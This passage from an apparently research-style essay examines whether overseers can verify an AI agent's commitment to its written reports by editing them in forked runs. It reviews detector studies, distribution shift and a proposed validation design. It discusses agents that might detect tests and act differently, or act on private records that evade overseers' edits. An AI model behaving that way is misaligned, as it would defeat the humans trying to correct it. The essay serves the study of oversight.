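So agreement between the copies seems to affect the model's output more than correct arithmetic does. This also allows a milder reading of the attention results, in which the model doesn't switch to a different way of working but always combines several sources and gives less weight to a number that conflicts with the others, as the agent with two rooms does. Kang and colleagues report that the original and the implied result often both had some probability at the same step, which fits this reading.

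An agent built on a language model may write the same value in several places, so the overseer should find every copy before changing the value. For example, the agent may have "red" in its plan, in a notes file and in its last message to the user. If it goes to the blue room only after the overseer has changed all three to "blue", its action does depend on what it has written, but correcting the plan alone won't redirect it.

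Scoring only the final answer can also hide whether the model openly corrected the error introduced by an edit. Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an edit and labelled 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in only 3.3%. In the rest, it returned to the right answer without openly correcting the error.

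The manuscript covers an easy task, and its main results come from one model. Freezing attention didn't help at every step, and both kinds of freezing made the model follow edits less often when it only had to copy out the final sum. A smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 relied on its written steps much more, so the size of the problem probably varies a lot between models.

### Do models notice that someone has edited their text?

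The check can give the wrong answer if the model recognises an edit as a test and behaves differently from how it would in use. It might follow edits only when it suspects a test, which would produce false passes, or reject them on principle, which would produce false failures. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a model could infer an evaluation's purpose from such edits and adjust its answers accordingly.

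Napa and colleagues found little sign that open models can reliably tell whether someone has altered their reasoning. Four reasoning models usually did only slightly better than guessing when warned that someone might have done so, and no better than chance without a warning. They were also about as good at spotting changes in other models' reasoning as in their own, so they probably detect oddities in a text instead of recognising that it isn't theirs. The most capable closed models may do better, but the researchers couldn't insert reasoning into them to test this.

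An edit can disturb a model that never mentions it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced a common word with an unrelated one while 19 open models were writing. The models stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than one reply in a thousand, but most replies became incoherent or fixated on the strange word. When models remarked on it, they tended to blame a typo or claim that they had been joking. All 19 also became less certain about what to write next, but this isn't evidence that they detected outside interference, since an odd word makes any text harder to continue. These substitutions were much stranger than changing "red" to "blue", so an ordinary check should cause less disruption.

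This fits what Kang and colleagues saw. Their model often wrote "wait" and corrected the sum, but it can detect an arithmetic mistake without detecting that someone else put it there.

An edit can disturb the agent even if the agent doesn't mention it, so the overseer needs a control edit that is just as odd but implies no change of action. A false location for an object the agent isn't fetching works better than overwriting "red" with "red", which contradicts nothing. Suppose an unedited agent goes to the red room in all 20 forks, but in only 14 of 20 after this control edit. The disturbance alone has changed the outcome of about six runs. If the agent then goes to the blue room in 13 of 20 forks when the overseer changes the relevant report, it has followed the edit about as often as the disturbance allowed, and a raw score of 65% would understate its commitment.

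## What evidence would show that the check works?

The check works if its verdict, recorded before anyone knows the outcome, predicts whether the agent's behaviour will follow its reports. The prediction has to hold in conditions that nobody used to train the agent or tune the check. Tuning includes choosing the number of forks, the passing score and the control edits.

The outcome also can't be a repeat of the check. If an overseer replaces "red" with "blue" in 12 forks and then in 12 more from the same moment, the two results will usually be similar, but this shows only that the measurement is repeatable. A better outcome is what the agent does later, for example when a user corrects its report after somebody moves the object, or when its report and a landmark indicate different rooms.

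Researchers who study explanations of language models haven't agreed on how to validate their tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers measure it through proxies whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), these measures differ in what they compare, how they score each comparison and how they combine the scores, with most taking an average and some a correlation.

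The choice of scoring rule could decide whether the check appears to work. Suppose the check estimates that three agents will follow 50%, 70% and 90% of corrections, and they actually follow 20%, 40% and 60%. The estimates correlate perfectly with the actual rates, but each is 30 points too high. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before they see any results.

### How often would a pass be wrong?

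The check needs testing in unfamiliar conditions because it may miss far more cases there. In an invented example, an overseer runs it at 1,000 moments. The agent isn't committed to its report at 50 of them, and the check is right 90% of the time whether or not the agent is committed, so it misses 5 of the 50. At another 1,000 moments, under changed conditions, the agent is uncommitted at 300. The check still passes 90% of the committed moments but detects only 60% of the uncommitted ones, so it misses 120.

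| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted moments | 50 | 300 |
| – that fail, correctly | 45 | 180 |
| – that pass, wrongly | 5 | 120 |
| Committed moments | 950 | 700 |
| – that pass, correctly | 855 | 630 |
| – that fail, wrongly | 95 | 70 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 5 / 860 = 0.6% | 120 / 750 = 16% |
| Share of failures that are wrong | 95 / 140 = 68% | 70 / 250 = 28% |

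In general, if u is the uncommitted share, d the share of uncommitted moments that the check detects, and s the share of committed moments that it passes, then

share of passes that are wrong = u(1 − d) / [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)s]

The two changes compound each other. The rise in uncommitted moments alone would make 4.5% of passes wrong, and the drop in detection alone would make 2.3% wrong. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 81% while wrong passes become about 27 times as common, so it doesn't reflect most of the damage. Failures, however, are more likely to be right after the shift. Before it, an overseer who stopped the agent at every failure would be mistaken two times out of three.

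The overseer would see the failure rate rise from 14% to 25% and could tell that something had changed. But if they assumed the check still detected 90% of uncommitted moments, they would estimate that the agent was uncommitted at about 19% of moments and that only 2.5% of passes were wrong. To correct these estimates, they would need a validation study that measures how well the check detects uncommitted moments in the new conditions.

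### The nearest existing test

No published study seems to meet this standard for agents. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It examines whether detectors, programs that judge whether a language model's answer came from its written reasoning, remain reliable when conditions change.

They took 750 problems in mathematics, common sense and other kinds of reasoning. Two models answered each problem under ten conditions, which included rewording, translation between English and Turkish, and planted hints. After filtering, the researchers had 14,996 reasoning traces, each a written piece of reasoning with its answer. They compared five existing types of detector with their own, also called SIFT. The table gives each detector's AUC, here the probability that it scores a faithful trace above an unfaithful one:

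| What the detector uses | Familiar conditions | New subject | Another model | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted hints | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Activity in the final layer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| A mix of behaviour and internal activity | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
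| SIFT: changes in internal activity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Every detector got worse in unfamiliar conditions. The detector in the second row is the closest to Roy and colleagues' check, because it learned from how answers changed when someone edited the reasoning. It was the best detector in familiar conditions but lost the most performance on average elsewhere, so intervening does not by itself protect a test against unfamiliar conditions. However, this detector was a small network that had learned which response patterns went with which label, and those patterns may have changed. An overseer who writes down the implied action in advance depends less on learned patterns. The result is a reason for caution about the check, but it doesn't measure the check's accuracy.

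Mohammad and colleagues also measured how often a detector changed its verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase. They trained each detector four times with different random seeds, the numbers that set its starting point and the order of its training data. They conclude that seeds, rather than the change in conditions, cause over 80% of the instability.

Their figures support this for only one of the six detectors. For the attention-based detector, verdicts changed in 28.2% of cases, and seeds accounted for 23.2 of those percentage points, or 82%. For the other five, seeds accounted for 27% to 30% of the instability, so the change in conditions caused most of it. In four of these five, the share is exactly 30.0%, which separate measurements would rarely produce. Repeating the training with several seeds is still a sensible precaution for a study of the check, but the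 results don't show that unfamiliar conditions are a minor problem.

SIFT tracks how a model's internal activity changes across layers and steps. Irrelevant edits changed its verdict in 10% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the other methods. On a score that combines this stability with sensitivity to real changes, SIFT scored 0.72 and the best existing detector scored 0.67. But averaging four copies of that detector, trained with different seeds, raised its score to 0.71. When both methods gave verdicts on 70% of traces, SIFT scored 0.64 and the averaged detector scored 0.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

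SIFT also abstained on 51% of traces, mostly unfamiliar ones. Translated traces made up 38% of the abstentions but only 12% of the verdicts. For traces from a different model, the figures were 42% and 15%. Abstaining is better than a confident mistake, but an overseer using such a detector would get most of its verdicts on familiar traces, where they are needed least. If the check can abstain, a study should report how often it does so in each condition.

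### How far to trust these results

Nobody can directly observe whether a piece of reasoning produced an answer, so Mohammad and colleagues had to approximate the correct verdicts. They planted hints that decided the answer without appearing in the reasoning, and they had experts judge reasoning traces. The experts' agreement was about 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

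They then tested whether changes such as paraphrasing had altered how the model reached its answer. In 600 pairs of traces, they replaced the reasoning with scrambled text and counted the reasoning as necessary if the answer changed. It changed in about 92% of pairs. But scrambled text can also change an answer by confusing the model, and this probably happened often, since no more than about 62% of traces carried a "faithful" label. The scrambling test also intervenes on the reasoning, so it can't independently validate a detector that relies on the same kind of intervention.

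The paper also contradicts itself in several places. Its main text lists eight models, but a discussion of limitations mentions only two, both with under 2 billion parameters. SIFT needs to read a model's internal activity, yet the eight include Claude 3 and GPT-4o, whose internal activity outsiders can't read. The formula for the combined score multiplies by the share of traces judged, so a detector that judges 49% of them can't score above 0.49, but the paper reports 0.72. It also gives SIFT's sensitivity to real changes as 0.76 in one place and 0.26 in another.

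Mohammad and colleagues' work is a preprint, and they promise to release all data and code on acceptance. None of the models they used is newer than 2025, so they are well behind the frontier of late 2026. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight. The general finding, that detectors lose accuracy in new conditions, is more plausible because it appears for all six and is common elsewhere in machine learning. Mohammad and colleagues recommend testing whether a detector's verdicts predict behaviour outside the training distribution, but they don't report such a test.

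### Agents that no edit can tell apart

*SIFT* also contains a theorem that limits what any study of the check could show. Let R(M) be the complete list of an agent M's responses to a fixed set of interventions, and let g be any rule that turns such a list into a verdict D:

D(M) = g(R(M))

If two agents respond identically, so that R(M₁) = R(M₂), then D(M₁) = D(M₂), because applying the same rule to the same list of responses gives the same result. Neither a better rule nor more forks can separate the agents while the set of interventions stays the same.

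For example, no amount of testing in the training building could distinguish the agent that switches to following the lamp in dim light from one that is fully committed.

A harder case is an agent that copies its report into a private record at each step and acts on the record. If the overseer edits the report before the agent copies it, the agent follows the edit, as it would if it acted on the report directly. The difference doesn't matter to an overseer who wants to correct the agent, as long as the copying continues. But if the agent copied only reports that it found plausible, it would ignore implausible edits, and an overseer who tried only plausible ones would not discover this.

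Mohammad and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to look inside the network. They prove that if two mechanisms differ on some internal measurement, a detector that uses that measurement can separate them. The proof doesn't identify which measurement to use or which mechanism is faithful. More varied interventions can also help. Mohammad and colleagues define faithfulness partly by how the answer would change under intervention, so if two mechanisms responded identically to every possible intervention, it would be hard to call one faithful and the other unfaithful. In practice, the check is limited because mechanisms that respond identically to the interventions tried so far might still differ on others.

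### Does reading internal activity predict behaviour?

Running forks takes a lot of compute, so the check also has to predict better than methods that need less. One set of alternatives is tools that read a model's internal activity. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested whether these tools help to predict what drives a model's behaviour.

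Their system looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour then occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the two parameters a and b, the model did so in 1 of 30. The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

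Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with the option of also using one of three tools for examining the target model's internal activity. One tool answers questions about the activity, one describes it in words, and one breaks it into labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this was true for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

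The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the tool that describes activity in words stated the causal link explicitly only 0.6% of the time. Probes have a similar problem, because they can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

The predictors weren't allowed to intervene on the model, because an edit could have revealed the answer. The study therefore doesn't show how well Roy and colleagues' check predicts behaviour, but it does weaken the case for one alternative. In Anthropic's post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that people should treat causal claims based on such tools as only "suggestive evidence" and ideally verify them with interventions. They add that interventions that isolate the suspected cause are often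 difficult to design.

The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier tests, where an investigator tried to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk appears in the model's internal activity as something unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt. A check might similarly do well on agents that researchers built to ignore their reports and worse on agents that came to ignore them during ordinary training.

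The scoring also left out edits that changed the behaviour by 15 to 50 points, which are the hardest cases to judge. An overseer can't leave those out, because an agent may well follow its report only some of the time.

### A study that could meet the standard

To know the right verdicts, researchers would need to build the agents' commitment to their reports themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) provides a precedent. It uses models edited so that researchers know which of two explanations is faithful, and counts how often a faithfulness metric scores that one higher.

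For the four-room building, researchers could wire one agent so that its policy receives the object's location only from its report, and another so that its policy receives the location from a private record. The agents that Roy and colleagues trained would be a useful addition but can't supply the right verdicts, because the evidence for their commitment comes from the check itself. The table lists a possible set of agents and how often each should follow an edit to its report:

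| What determines where the agent goes | Ordinary light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Its report | Always | Always |
| A private record of the location | Never | Never |
| A lamp that usually stands beside the object | Never | Never |
| Its report, but only if its memory is blank | Never | Never |
| Its report in ordinary light, the lamp in dim light | Always | Never |
| Its report 60% of the time, otherwise its private record | 60% | 60% |

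These figures assume that the agent's memory is intact and that the edit names a room the agent wouldn't otherwise have entered. If the test wiped the memory, the fourth agent would look fully committed. Researchers should record a score and not just a pass or a failure. If the passing score were 7 out of 12 forks, the last agent would pass about two times in three, and the verdict would depend mostly on luck.

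In the training building, all the agents should give equally accurate reports and act on the same locations, so that nobody can identify the uncommitted ones just by watching. One team would build the agents and choose the test conditions. A second team, without knowing how any agent works, would tune the check in the training building and in a few altered versions of that building. The second team would then fix every setting, run the check in new conditions and hand over its verdicts before seeing any outcomes.

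The new conditions should include several kinds of shift, for example:

- dim light or repainted walls
- a lamp that no longer stands beside the object
- a different arrangement of rooms
- new wording in the reports
- a new task, such as delivering the object instead of fetching it

Results need to be reported separately for each kind of change, because a check tuned on lighting changes may work only on those. Each test should include control edits that are as odd as the real ones but give the agent no reason to act differently.

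Some tests should run the forks in an imperfect copy of the building, because a real overseer may have nothing better. An overseer with perfect forks could often watch what happens in them and would not need a general verdict on the agent's commitment. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has a related weakness, because anyone able to sample from the model could run the edit instead of predicting its result.

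The researchers would then let the original agents continue. In some trials, they would move the object out of sight, correct the agent's report and record where the agent goes. In other trials, they would leave the report alone and arrange for the lamp, the private record and the report to point to different rooms. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) similarly scores explanations by having an evaluator use them to predict a model's behaviour in unseen situations, then checking whether that behaviour occurs. It also distinguishes how often the predictions are right from how much of the behaviour they cover, which a check that can abstain needs to do too.

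A monitor that only reads should make predictions at the same moments as the check and with the same computing budget. If the check uses 12 edited forks and 8 controls, the monitor should get 20 unedited forks as well as the agent's reports and past actions. Unedited forks show directly what the agent will do if nobody interferes, so the check may be no better at predicting that. It should be better at predicting whether a correction will work.

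A trained predictor would be another good comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8. Other models trained on the same data predicted each model's behaviour as well as it did itself, so the skill apparently didn't depend on a model having special access to its own internal states.

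The study would need many separately trained agents, because a thousand forks of one agent provide evidence about only that agent. Mohammad and colleagues base their statistics on 750 problems rather than 14,996 traces for a similar reason. Suppose the study includes 50 uncommitted agents for one kind of shift and the check detects 45 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 78% to 97%. If 30% of real moments were uncommitted and the check passed 90% of the committed ones, between about 1.6% and 9.4% of its passes could be wrong. An overseer might accept 1.6% for an agent that issues small refunds but not for one that delivers medicine.

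### Results that would count against the check

The check would fail most clearly if it predicted responses to corrections in new conditions no better than the monitor that only reads. It would also count against the check if it often passed agents that use a private record, if agents that follow their reports more often didn't score higher, or if control edits changed behaviour about as often as real ones. A good average could hide any of these failures if it occurred in only one kind of shift.

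Roy and colleagues' claim that the check is especially useful outside the training distribution needs stronger evidence, namely that the check's advantage over reading is larger in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. Suppose the monitor is right 88% of the time in the training building and the check 92%. Figures of 65% and 85% in new conditions would support the claim. At 65% and 69%, the check would still be useful, but no more so than in training. At 65% and 64%, it would no longer help in the conditions for which Roy and colleagues recommend it.

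The results could also differ between the wired agents and the ordinarily trained ones. Researchers are more certain of the right verdicts for the wired agents, but overseers will mostly deal with agents that nobody wired to follow or ignore their reports. If the check beat the monitor only on the wired agents, overseers would have little reason to use it.
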